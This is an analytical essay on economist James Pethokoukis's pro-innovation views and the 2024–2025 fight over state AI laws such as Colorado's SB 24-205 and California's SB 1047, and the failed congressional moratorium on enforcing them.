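# James Pethokoukis on State AI Laws and Federal Preemption

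## Who James Pethokoukis is and what federal preemption means

James Pethokoukis is an American economic policy analyst and journalist who argues for faster technological progress and against regulation driven by fear of new technology. He is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market, right-leaning think tank in Washington, and writes a newsletter called "Faster, Please!". One of his subjects is the fight over who should regulate artificial intelligence in the United States. State legislatures have been writing AI laws, and he discussed their bills with the technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer in 2024. Since then, some members of Congress have tried to override those laws at the federal level, which is known as federal preemption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that big technology companies have pushed for it.

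Pethokoukis came to AEI from journalism. According to the Breakthrough Institute's biography of him, he was Washington columnist for Reuters Breakingviews, the news agency's commentary arm, and before that business editor and economics columnist at *US News & World Report*. He holds the DeWitt Wallace Chair at AEI and is a CNBC contributor. His newsletter has a companion podcast, *Faster, Please! — The Podcast*, which began in 2022 and had reached 95 episodes by mid-2026.

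### "Up wing" and the Great Downshift

His general outlook is clearest in his book *The Conservative Futurist*, published in October 2023. He started writing it in the summer of 2020, when the country could not supply its people with masks. In a 2023 podcast interview with Human Progress, he said he had first planned a gloomy book about the future America failed to get. Then a Covid vaccine arrived in record time, which struck him as "a strange thing for a failed country to do", and the book became more hopeful. By "conservative" he means preserving liberal democracy and market capitalism and handing them on in better shape, and he has little patience with nostalgia for the 1950s.

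The book relies more on another term, "up wing", a play on "left wing" and "right wing" that Pethokoukis told Human Progress he did not coin. For him, an up winger is anyone, Democrat or Republican, who thinks people have the tools and the will to build a better future and who accepts that the change will sometimes hurt. Down wingers, also found in both parties, have what he calls a "pessimistic and nostalgic worldview that resists change and fears the future", a line highlighted in OSV's *Are You An Up Wing Thinker?*, a 2023 guide to his newsletter. He gave Human Progress a rough test for spotting them. A person is down wing if their first response to advances in AI is that it will kill us or take all our jobs, or if they treat a new technology as "guilty until proven innocent". He also applies the test to his own side. When the magazine *Compact* ran an essay against AI in the summer of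 2026, he answered with *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI* (2026).

The label rests on a claim about economic history. From 1948 to 1973 the American economy grew about 4 percent a year and output per hour about 3 percent, according to the introduction to his book, which Hachette Book Group offers as *An Excerpt of Conservative Futurist*. Economists attribute a third of that growth in output per hour to better-trained workers and more equipment, and the other two-thirds to innovation, which they call total factor productivity. Growth then slowed abruptly and, apart from a burst around the late 1990s, has stayed slow. Pethokoukis calls this the Great Downshift. Because growth compounds, output per hour doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent a year but takes about 47 years at half that rate.

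Estimates of the slowdown's cost vary. In a 2023 newspaper column, Pethokoukis wrote that Americans would be as much as 50 percent richer without it. The Washington Examiner's *The optimistic conservative's guide to the future* reports his book's estimate as an economy almost twice as large, with a median household income of $125,000 instead of $70,000. On The Ezra Klein Show's *A Conservative Futurist and a Supply-Side Liberal Walk Into a Podcast* (2024), he said the economy might be two or three times as large. These figures are best read as the cost of the whole slowdown. They do not measure the cost of regulation, and Pethokoukis does not say they do. He grants that the great inventions of the industrial age had yielded most of their gains by 1973, and that new ideas may have become harder to find.

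He blames policy for how the country responded. He says that after winning the space race, Washington cut research spending as a share of the economy and began to regulate "as if regulation would have no impact on innovation". He told Human Progress that "we regulated, up-wing 1.0 away", using "up-wing 1.0" to mean the optimistic years from 1955 to 1973. He says he is not against clean air or unleaded petrol. He objects to laws that made it hard to build anything, especially nuclear reactors, and to a culture that came to expect decline.

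Klein, a liberal who shares the worry about how little America builds, objected that if American rules did the damage, some other rich country should have avoided the mistake and grown much faster, and none has. France generates far more of its power from nuclear reactors and still has no energy "too cheap to meter". Pethokoukis replied that other countries made their own mistakes and that some causes of the slowdown were common to all of them. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't settle how much of the slowdown was due to regulation. The narrower claim, that the laws of the 1970s made building slower and more expensive, is much better supported, and Klein accepts it.

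### Counting what a rule delays

Pethokoukis applies this history to AI. He opposes the precautionary principle, which in the European Commission's wording lets institutions take protective measures before anyone knows how real or serious a risk is. He objects that it leaves out opportunity cost, the benefits people forgo when a technology comes late or never. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful, but not when a slower AI industry fails to help discover a drug.

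In October 2023 he argued against President Biden's executive order on AI, which used the Defense Production Act to make companies share the results of their "red team" safety tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. "Tech progress delayed is tech progress denied", he wrote in *Biden threatens to stifle US tech innovation* (2023), a *New York Post* column reposted by the blog Awesome Capital. ChatGPT was not yet a year old, and in his view nobody could tell which problems would be the big ones. He also argued that consumer-protection law and the courts already covered AI products, and that early rules might favour Microsoft and Google over newcomers. He did see a role for government in funding research, perhaps including a federal "moonshot" on AI safety, and in dealing with particular problems as they appeared.

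Pethokoukis therefore judges a rule by the harm it prevents, the benefits it delays, and the chance that it is wrong and stays wrong. He returns often to the last of these. His usual example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the 1970 law that requires environmental reviews of federal projects. In *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI*, a newsletter essay from about May 2024, he argues that the law's faults were obvious almost immediately and that half a century later Congress is still making only minor changes to it. He illustrates this with the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, begun in 1967 and finished in 1979 after the discovery of a small endangered fish, the snail darter. The book attributes the delay to NEPA, but when talking to Klein he attributed it to the Endangered Species Act, which better fits a delay involving an endangered fish.

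His counter-example is the internet of the 1990s, which Washington largely left alone. In the same essay, he discusses law professor Eric Goldman's argument that the early internet had legal protection that generative AI lacks, notably Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Pethokoukis called this "a really good point" and added that no equivalent law holds back overregulation of AI, "particularly on the state level". He wrote that a year before Congress took up the moratorium, the 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing AI-specific laws for a fixed number of years.

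His view is harder to defend if AI could do catastrophic damage, because a delay might then be worthwhile. He addresses this in *AI acceleration*, a "Faster, Please!" essay from January 2025, drawing on a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on growth and the risk of human extinction. Suppose safe AI is ten steps away and the steps in between are dangerous. A society that completes them in five years spends a quarter as long in danger as one that needs twenty. It also gets richer sooner, and rich societies spend more on safety. He concludes that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all".

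The first half of that argument depends on the kind of danger involved. If the risk builds up with every year spent on a rung, speed helps. If it comes from moving up a rung, perhaps because each new model might do something its makers did not foresee, going faster doesn't reduce the risk of each step and leaves less time to check the next one. Pethokoukis does mention a dissenter, the Stanford economist Chad Jones, who finds that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about pushing AI forward for economic gain alone, unless it also helps them live longer. Pethokoukis also writes in his own book that rich countries can solve problems as they arise "assuming adequate governance", which leaves room for some rules. The essay contrasts "targeted regulation" with a broad slowdown, and he told Klein he would look hard at specific uses of AI.

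Klein's best objection was political. He said that letting AI run free would lead to a disaster or a loss of trust, and then to much harsher regulation, which is more or less what happened to nuclear power. Pethokoukis said that fast growth makes people more confident and less averse to risk. Klein pointed out that the regulation of the 1970s came at the end of a long boom. Pethokoukis partly conceded this and said he hoped people had learned from the fifty years since. This is probably the weakest part of his position, since light regulation won't last if the public won't tolerate it. Still, he has not softened. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026), he wrote "Yikes" about the Trump administration considering an approval process for the most capable models, like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for drugs.

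### How preemption works

Preemption concerns which government may regulate AI, a separate issue from whether and how soon to regulate it, discussed above. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express from implied preemption. In express preemption, Congress states in the statute which state laws it displaces. In implied preemption, the statute doesn't say so, but a court infers it because federal rules already fill the whole field, because nobody could obey both laws at once, or because the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to do. Congress can also limit preemption with a savings clause, which names kinds of state law that the statute leaves in force, as a guide from Duke University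 (2022) explains. The AI dispute is mostly about express preemption, so it depends almost entirely on the statute's wording.

A hypothetical company sells software that ranks job applicants, offering the same product in three states with different laws.

| State | Notice to applicants | Audit for bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ten days before the software ranks them | None |
| B | On the application form | Every year, by an outside auditor, with published results |
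| C | After a rejection, with the main reasons | Every two years, by the company itself, filed with the state |

These laws form a patchwork, a set of differing state laws that a company selling nationwide must follow all at once. The company can build three versions, or it can use one version everywhere that provides early notice, notice on the form, reasons after a rejection, a yearly outside audit and State C's filing. Complying is a nuisance, and a worse one for a firm of fifteen people than for a firm of fifteen thousand, but it is possible because the three laws don't contradict one another. If a fourth state banned handing applicants' data to outside auditors, there might be no single version that satisfied all four laws. The burden therefore depends less on the number of state laws than on how much each one requires and whether they conflict.

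Now suppose Congress passes a law that requires notice on the application form and an outside audit every two years, and that expressly displaces state laws on notice and audits for hiring software. The company then has one set of rules to follow. Applicants in State A gain an audit, while those in State B get one every two years instead of every year, and those in State C no longer learn why the software turned them down. A savings clause might keep each state's ordinary law against job discrimination in force. Congress could instead make its rule a minimum and let states require more, but then much of the patchwork of state rules would remain.

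Alternatively, Congress could bar the states from enforcing their notice and audit duties without replacing them. This option would reduce the company's compliance costs the most, but an applicant in any of the three states might never learn that software did the ranking. If the ban doesn't cover general laws, the applicant could still sue for discrimination, but that is hard to do without knowing the software was used.

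Both kinds of preemption have precedents, which Bullock (2025) describes in *AI Federalism*. Federal law stops states from imposing their own differing requirements on medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates. By contrast, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while Congress was cutting its own rules in the same areas. But that act covered a narrow subject that regulators had known for decades, and it left alone state laws on airlines' liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else. The 2025 moratorium would have been much broader, covering almost any state law aimed at AI.

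### The two questions in dispute

Preemption involves two issues, and answering one does not settle the other, but people on both sides tend to argue as if there were only one.

One question is whether differing state laws do serious harm. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says they do, because complying state by state raises the cost of selling nationwide and hits small firms hardest, even when their products are harmless. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* replies that the complaint "rings hollow", since carmakers and almost every other consumer industry already cope with local rules. Bullock, writing in November 2025, takes a middle position. He says that most state AI bills never become law and that the laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers, but he takes seriously the worry that early rules could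 lock the industry into a bad path. Pethokoukis makes a similar point about NEPA, so showing that few state laws are burdensome today would not by itself answer him.

The other question is whether Congress should block state laws before it has written rules of its own. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, objects in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026) to a Trump administration proposal to penalize states for their AI safety rules "without any federal substitute". Bullock would have Congress displace state law only on the matters its own policy covers. A federal law protecting AI whistleblowers, for instance, would override state AI whistleblower laws but not state laws on self-driving cars.

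Pethokoukis' general outlook suggests a fairly clear answer to the first question and a much less clear one to the second. Someone who doubts that lawmakers can get AI rules right this early, or fix them later, has reason to fear fifty legislatures writing them. The same doubt applies to a single federal rulebook, which would spread any mistake to every state at once, and Pethokoukis' 2023 column attacked Washington. It also applies to a ban on state laws, which is another early decision about a technology nobody can predict. Bullock starts from the same uncertainty and concludes that Congress should not try to settle the division of power all at once.

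## State AI bills spread beyond California, 2024 to spring 2025

On 17 May 2024, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed Senate Bill 24-205, a law against discrimination by AI systems. A few days later Pethokoukis recorded *My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*, episode 49 of his podcast. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that the tracking service MultiState listed 738 AI bills pending in the United States that morning. He thought 111 of them were in Congress, which would leave about 627 in the states. The tally omitted cities such as New York, which already had a law on hiring software.

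Thierer thought Washington had calmed down about AI. A year earlier, senators had praised Sam Altman of OpenAI for suggesting that the government license AI systems. Now a bipartisan Senate group led by Chuck Schumer had recommended a lot of spending and left the details to the committees. The states worried him far more. Of the 80 bills pending in New York, he said, "any half of them would be a disaster", and he said California had a bill, almost certainly SB 1047, that was "bigger and badder" than Colorado's. He predicted a patchwork of state laws and a reversal of the hands-off approach Washington took to the internet in the 1990s.

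Pethokoukis' main contribution was "my little amateurish thought experiment", in which a Chinese company such as Tencent or Alibaba released ChatGPT in November 2022 and claimed to be two or three years ahead. He thought the shock would have been "bigger than Sputnik", and that Americans would be asking who was to blame for a massive defeat instead of talking about lost jobs or *The Terminator*. Thierer admitted that he had stolen the Sputnik line for a congressional hearing, and *Thierer Testimony* (2024), his written statement, cites an October 2023 essay by Pethokoukis. The experiment makes a good point about politics, since it suggests that a country is free to worry about AI partly because it is ahead. But it gives no reason to think that a state rule on hiring software would make America lose its lead.

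### A gridlocked Congress

Thierer said Congress was too dysfunctional to carry out its bad ideas. Pethokoukis called that "a big positive" and "a tailwind for this technology". He said that while Congress floundered, the technology would improve, investors would put in more money, people would find more uses for it, and the downside of botched regulation would become more obvious. Thierer agreed and added that delay gives a technology the chance to "prove itself a little bit". A few weeks earlier, Pethokoukis had ended his essay on Eric Goldman with a similar hope, that AI progress would "wildly outpace the speed of regulatory advancement".

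Gridlock in Congress does not slow down the states, which Thierer called "the biggest problem". Pethokoukis then asked him, "So you want Congress to take this away from the states?" Thierer said he did. He wanted a learning period, his term for a temporary halt to new rules while lawmakers study a technology, but he saw almost no chance of getting one because none of the 111 federal bills dealt with state regulation. Pethokoukis next asked what those bills did contain. He neither endorsed nor opposed preemption in the interview.

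The gridlock that keeps Congress from regulating AI also keeps it from stopping the states from doing so, a tension that neither man resolved. Gridlock also gives the states a reason to act. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, saw the lack of federal AI rules as an opening for his state, which had already set its own rules on privacy, net neutrality and social media, Fortune (2024) reported. A Los Angeles Times (2024) editorial warned against waiting too long to act, noting that lawmakers were still catching up on data privacy. The gridlock Pethokoukis welcomed may therefore have produced more AI rules overall, and sooner, than a functioning Congress would have.

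In theory, Congress could act once to block state AI laws and then take no further action. That should appeal to anyone who sees congressional dysfunction as an advantage. It would still require a majority in a Congress that, as Thierer put it, "can't get basics done".

Pethokoukis' other pieces from that month don't make clear where he stood. On the day Polis signed the Colorado bill, AEI posted *Regulating AI* (2024), Pethokoukis' interview with his colleague Bronwyn Howell. In it he repeated his 2023 point that existing law already covers AI products, and added recalls, product liability, negligence, defective design and property to his list of examples. He asked why anyone would assume all of it was "somehow wildly inadequate to the task", and complained of "an amazing absence of humility" among people in a rush to regulate. Negligence, product liability and property are mostly matters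 of state law, decided in state courts, so he was content to let states deal with harm from AI through their existing general rules, but he distrusted new rules written for AI.

Pethokoukis does not discuss SB 1047 or any other state bill by name in these three pieces. Will Rinehart, whose opinions of the California bill are his own, followed it at AEI from May 2024 until it reached the governor's desk, when he published *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (2024).

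### What the bills required

SB 1047 would have applied only to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. Operators of large data centres would have had to check who their customers were. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that this last requirement was a major issue in itself but had barely come up in the debate because the bill contained so much else.

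According to Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, the bill passed the state Senate 32 to 1 in May, the Assembly 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate again 30 to 9. Between these votes, Wiener dropped a proposed new state office for frontier models and a penalty for perjury. OpenAI warned that companies might leave California, and Nancy Pelosi urged a veto, but Bengio (2024), one of the founders of modern deep learning, called the bill "a bare minimum" for regulating frontier models.

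Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a risky setting or for critical decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos 'well-intentioned' AI safety bill* (2024). But by his own count he signed 17 other AI bills from the same session, and Ball took the veto message to mean that California would become the country's main AI regulator if necessary.

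Colorado's law regulates AI by use, which is roughly what Newsom said SB 1047 failed to do. A system is "high-risk" if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, education, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. If a landlord with 200 employees buys software to screen tenants, for example, the software's developer must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, give the landlord documentation of the system's data and known risks, and tell the state attorney general if it learns that the system has discriminated. The landlord must also take reasonable care, run a risk-management programme, assess the system's effects every year and tell applicants that it uses AI. It must give applicants it turns down the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where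 feasible.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and businesses with fewer than 50 employees can be exempt from several of its duties. The duties were due to start in February 2026, but the legislature later postponed them.

The most contested part is the definition of discrimination, which a Postmedia column quotes as including any "unlawful differential treatment or impact". A company can therefore break the law without meaning to treat anyone unfairly. Polis criticized this as he signed the bill. The Dispatch found it extraordinary that a governor would criticize a bill in such detail while signing it. Polis also worried about a patchwork of state laws and would have preferred a single federal approach.

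Pethokoukis has said he would look hard at specific uses of AI, and this law formally regulates uses. But it covers so many, from insurance to schooling, that it's hard to imagine he had such a law in mind.

In Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, Ball counts nearly 20 other states where some version of the Colorado template had appeared by early 2025. Virginia's legislature passed one such bill, HB 2094, with similar duties of care, documentation and impact assessment for high-risk systems. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March 2025. He argued that existing law already protected consumers and that the bill would most burden small firms and startups without large compliance departments.

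Texas came close to adopting Colorado's approach, then backed away. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, filed the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, or TRAIGA, in December 2024. His first version, HB 1709, included Colorado's requirements for reasonable care and impact assessments, and applied them to distributors as well as developers and deployers. In March 2025 he replaced it with HB 149, which dropped nearly all of those requirements for private companies. The new version bans a short list of intentional acts, such as building AI to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that an unequal outcome alone doesn't prove intent. It also gives companies 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, and sets up a "sandbox" where they can test products with some rules suspended. Governor Greg Abbott signed it that June.

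Bills copying the framework mostly failed elsewhere. Ball, who calls the framework "deeply stupid", attributes this partly to Colorado's miserable experience implementing its own law.

### The fragmentation argument

Thierer's warning about a patchwork summarizes a longer argument. States are writing many AI bills, and the resulting laws will put different, even conflicting, duties on the same product. Complying will carry high fixed costs, which are much the same for firms of any size, so small firms will suffer most and the United States will lose ground to China. By mid-2024 Pethokoukis had used several parts of this argument (overregulation by states, rules that favour giant companies, and the rivalry with China), but he had not yet joined them into a case for preemption.

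The bill counts are real, but they cover different things.

| Date | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 738 | Pending bills, about 111 of them federal |
| All of 2024 | 636 | State bills |
| March 2025 | Nearly 900 | AI measures, mostly state bills |
| November 2025 | Over 1,100 | All AI proposals that year |

Thierer gave the first figure on the podcast, and The Dispatch published the second, which also came from MultiState. The other two come from his think tank, the R Street Institute, in *Don't let the states derail America's AI revolution* (2025) and a later commentary (2025).

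Few of these bills became law. According to Joshua Levine's June 2025 paper for the Cato Institute, governors signed fewer than 100 of the 600-odd bills of 2024. For 2025, the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, an opinion piece hostile to state regulation, cites a count of roughly 100 measures enacted, which would be about one in ten of that year's bills. Most of what passed was mild. Levine reports that by May 2024, 28 states had passed laws to study AI, 18 had made it a crime to create deepfake pornography of someone without their consent, and 14 had laws on deepfakes in elections. He names only Colorado and Utah as having regulated AI models themselves, and Utah's law mainly explains how existing rules apply and offers companies temporary relief from some of them.

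Ball went through the 1,000-plus bills of 2025 and came to a similar conclusion. He judged the vast majority "not worthy of concern" because they ordered reports or repeated existing state law. Several dozen would have imposed real regulation. This assessment is more credible coming from Ball, who wants less state regulation and had been among the first to complain about a "torrent" of bills.

Still, a single law can matter if the state is big enough. Levine describes a "Sacramento Effect", in which companies design their products to suit California and everyone else gets the California version. This fear is reasonable, but it differs from the fear of a patchwork of state laws. If every company builds to California's rules, there is one national standard, chosen by people whom most Americans can't vote out. Thierer has made both complaints. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland,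 2025), a rebuttal from the Consumer Federation of America, quotes him predicting that California and New York would "take the lead in shaping national AI policy".

It is harder to judge how much the duties conflict. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* objects that each state defines AI in its own way and adds its own assessments, reports and audits. Privacy law is the best precedent. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* describes businesses struggling with state privacy laws that set conflicting standards for consent. In the spring of 2025, though, most of the conflict between state AI laws was still hypothetical. The broad bills shared a template that only Colorado had enacted, and they would have overlapped more than they clashed. Uncertainty was the better complaint at that point, because a company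 planning a product for 2026 couldn't know whether it would face one such law or twenty.

A narrow law can also be hard to obey. Ball was more alarmed by two such laws, which Nevada and Illinois passed later in 2025 to keep AI out of mental health care. He imagines a user who tells a chatbot that they feel depressed and lonely and want help cheering up. He reads the laws as requiring the chatbot to refuse, and he can't see how a developer could reliably make it do so. A firm operating only in Illinois would have the same difficulty, so his example is an argument against bad laws more than against a patchwork of state laws.

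The evidence on costs is thin. Levine's paper, like Pethokoukis' own case against precaution, is about opportunity cost, but it doesn't estimate what any state AI law costs. Its figures compare the United States with Europe. Of the world's 50 largest technology firms, 36 are American and 3 are European, and in 2023 American startups attracted 165 percent more venture capital than those in the European Union. Levine calls European regulation "a key culprit", but he doesn't separate its effects from those of Europe's shallower capital markets and many languages. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the EU's data-protection law and its AI Act are each a single set of rules for the whole bloc. If they did the damage, they did it by being heavy, and a heavy federal law would do the same. Levine also overstates Colorado's law when he says it prohibits innovations whose safety nobody has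 shown in advance. The law requires reasonable care and paperwork, but not permission to launch.

Whether a state AI bill hurts small firms depends on its terms, and SB 1047 would not have applied to most of them. Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* defended the bill. Only the biggest developers would have met its threshold of $100 million spent on a single model, and for them a safety plan and an audit are a small expense. Critics such as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li replied that the bill would harm startups and academics indirectly, because they build on open models that large developers might stop releasing. The bill also fits poorly with Pethokoukis' 2023 warning that quick rules might benefit giants. OpenAI, which the bill would have covered, opposed it, although its rival Anthropic eventually gave it cautious support.

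The worry about small firms applies most strongly to Colorado's law. It covers ordinary businesses that merely use AI, and dozens of small companies and startups in the state told Polis they were worried. A business with 60 employees is too big for the exemption and probably too small to have a compliance department. Fixed compliance costs would matter to such a firm, and identical rules in every state would spare it only the extra cost of dealing with differences between state laws.

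The argument about competition with China is the weakest part of the case against state AI laws. At the September 2025 congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer argued that AI systems improve as more people use them, so splitting up the American market makes them worse and helps foreign rivals. This is plausible, but it requires state laws costly enough to keep products off the market in some states, and in spring 2025 Colorado's law had not even taken effect. State laws also apply equally to Chinese and American companies that sell there. Since August 2023, China has itself required security assessments for chatbots offered to the public, which is closer to government approval than anything in Colorado's law.

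## The moratorium on state AI laws in Congress, May to July 2025

A year after Thierer told Pethokoukis that a learning period had almost no chance, House Republicans put one into President Trump's main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. This wording appears in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, which defends the measure. Because the ban covered existing laws as well as new ones, it would have suspended Colorado's law and many narrower ones. It would also have suspended local laws, including a Portland law that Hung (2026) uses to ask what room such a ban leaves for "any local voice".

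States could still have enforced general laws that treat AI like any other product, and laws that make AI easier to deploy. Before the House voted, the drafters added an exemption for laws with criminal penalties and limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce", according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The second change probably excluded few systems, since almost every commercial AI product crosses state lines. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May.

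No known article or interview by Pethokoukis from May to July 2025 takes a position on the moratorium, though he may have discussed it in the subscriber-only part of his newsletter. Some of his earlier views fit it. He had told Howell that existing law already covered AI products, and the House text left general law in place while suspending rules written specifically for AI. He feared that early rules would stay in force after their mistakes became clear, and a pause would have prevented most early state rules. In introducing his interview with Thierer, he had written that many politicians saw the loss of America's competitive edge as "a much more real threat" than existential risk from AI. Supporters of the moratorium made a similar argument.

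Some of his other views fit the moratorium less well. He told Klein he would look hard at specific uses of AI, but the House text would have stopped states from writing AI rules even for specific uses. Three weeks after the Senate rejected the provision, he reviewed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in *Trump’s New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* (2025). He gave the White House credit for honestly presenting the plan as "a stab at geostrategic competitiveness policy". This qualified praise was for a different document and does not show that he supported the moratorium.

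### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have no real effect on the budget out of reconciliation bills. A ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises federal money, so it would probably have failed that test.

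Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal fund for broadband paid out through the states. A state that took the money could not regulate AI for ten years. This also gave states a choice they lacked under the House text, since they could refuse the money and keep their laws. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, supporters also began calling the moratorium a "temporary pause".

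The pressure on a state depended on how much money it stood to lose. Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce’s A.I. Moratorium* reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, let the provision stay in the bill. But the Brennan Center explains that the parliamentarian allowed the condition to affect only $500 million in new funding. Alvarez (2025), writing for the liberal Center for American Progress, compares that with the $42.5 billion in all of BEAD. The new funding averages $10 million a state, while BEAD averages $850 million. California could easily have given up $10 million to keep its AI laws. A condition that small would have worked best on poorer states with few AI laws, which were not the states that worried supporters.

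At the end of June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she had long worked on children's safety online. The compromise cut the pause to five years and let states enforce laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not unduly burden AI systems. That condition could have negated much of the exception, because a law against AI voice cloning burdens AI systems by design.

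The deal lasted less than a day. Transformer's writer admits in *Who really won the moratorium fight?* that he had just told his followers that the AI safety movement kept losing every major policy fight when Blackburn withdrew. *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium* quotes her as saying that until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, sponsored an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate passed it 99 to 1 early on 1 July, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

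### Republicans on both sides

The Dispatch describes a Republican Party divided over the moratorium. Traditional Republicans supported it because they disliked regulation, and China hawks because they wanted to win the AI race with China. Populists opposed it because they feared for jobs, as did parts of the New Right that feared what AI would do to society. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* lists Americans for Prosperity and the Club for Growth among the supporters. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* names Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and the House Freedom Caucus as opponents. Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene also ended up opposing it, along with Bernie Sanders and the unions.

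Many of these opponents had practical objections. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law to protect children from harms involving AI. She told Transformer, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the moratorium would undo the law and that her legislature would not meet again for two years. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn counted 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who had spoken out against the provision.

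They also appealed to federalism, the conservative principle that states should run their own affairs. Americans for Tax Reform answered that AI is "plainly interstate commerce", which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. This argument is convincing for the training of a large model, since the developer sells the same product everywhere. It is weaker for a Denver landlord who uses software to screen local tenants, a use the House text also covered.

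Pethokoukis criticized the populist wing that September, after Hawley spoke at a nationalist conservative conference in Washington. Hawley warned of a "caste system" in which genetically modified people would rule over the rest. In *Luddite's lament* (2025), Pethokoukis called the speech "thoroughly Down Wing" and pointed out that the technology industry Hawley had once dismissed as shallow had since restored American spaceflight and helped produce a vaccine. He was disputing Hawley's view of the technology, which is a separate issue from whether Missouri may regulate it.

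### What the 99–1 vote measured

The margin of the moratorium's defeat exaggerates how much opposition there was, though Hung reads the vote as a clear rejection. Lux Capital's *The AI backlash scares the hell out of me* identifies Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator who voted to keep the provision, so Cruz must have voted to strike his own proposal. By then the deal had collapsed and the provision was going to lose, so senators who liked the idea had little to gain from voting to keep it.

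The real contest was closer, because an amendment to strike the provision needed only four Republicans to join the 47 Democrats and independents who sit with them. Blackburn, Hawley and Paul made three. The margin in the House was even tighter. Greene had voted for the bill in May, but Caldwell (2025) reports in *Could Artificial Intelligence Regulation Fight Doom ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’?* that by late June she was threatening to vote against it if the AI provision survived. If everyone else had voted as before, her switch would have defeated the bill. Republican leaders therefore had a strong reason to drop the provision even if most of their members supported it.

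Alvarez also thinks the vote had more to do with how Cruz's provision was drafted than with near-unanimous opposition to a ban. Her reading is credible partly because she opposes this kind of preemption and calls the moratorium dangerous. Blackburn wanted "federally preemptive legislation" but objected to blocking the states before it existed. Senators never voted separately on the five-year version, so nobody knows how it would have done. Supporters didn't treat the matter as closed. Erwin, in *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, urged Congress to put the moratorium in its next reconciliation bill.

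### Thierer's case for a learning period

The idea for the moratorium came from a 2024 R Street Institute proposal, according to the institute's *In dramatic reversal, Senate kills AI-law moratorium*. Thierer restated it in April 2025 to the House committee that later wrote the provision, in his *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025). He argued that lawmakers would write better rules once they had seen what AI does, and that by then it might be too late to undo fifty sets of early state rules. On 21 May, the day before the House vote, he told a subcommittee that American developers were caught between heavy European rules and the "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates (*Adam Thierer Testimony*, 2025).

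He cites three precedents, which support his argument to very different degrees: the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and a moratorium on safety rules for commercial space passengers.

The Telecommunications Act barred states and cities from keeping companies out of the telephone business. But it also gave the Federal Communications Commission many duties, including forcing the established phone companies to open their networks to rivals. Congress removed state barriers to make room for a federal plan, which is different from removing them while it was still considering one.

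The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a much better match. For three years, it stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access or special taxes on online sales, and Congress put no federal tax in their place. States could still charge ordinary sales tax, much as the moratorium would have let them apply ordinary consumer law. Unlike the 2025 provision, which required no study, the act also created a commission to examine the subject and report back. The act covered only taxes, so it cost states some revenue, whereas preventing states from regulating AI may leave residents without protection.

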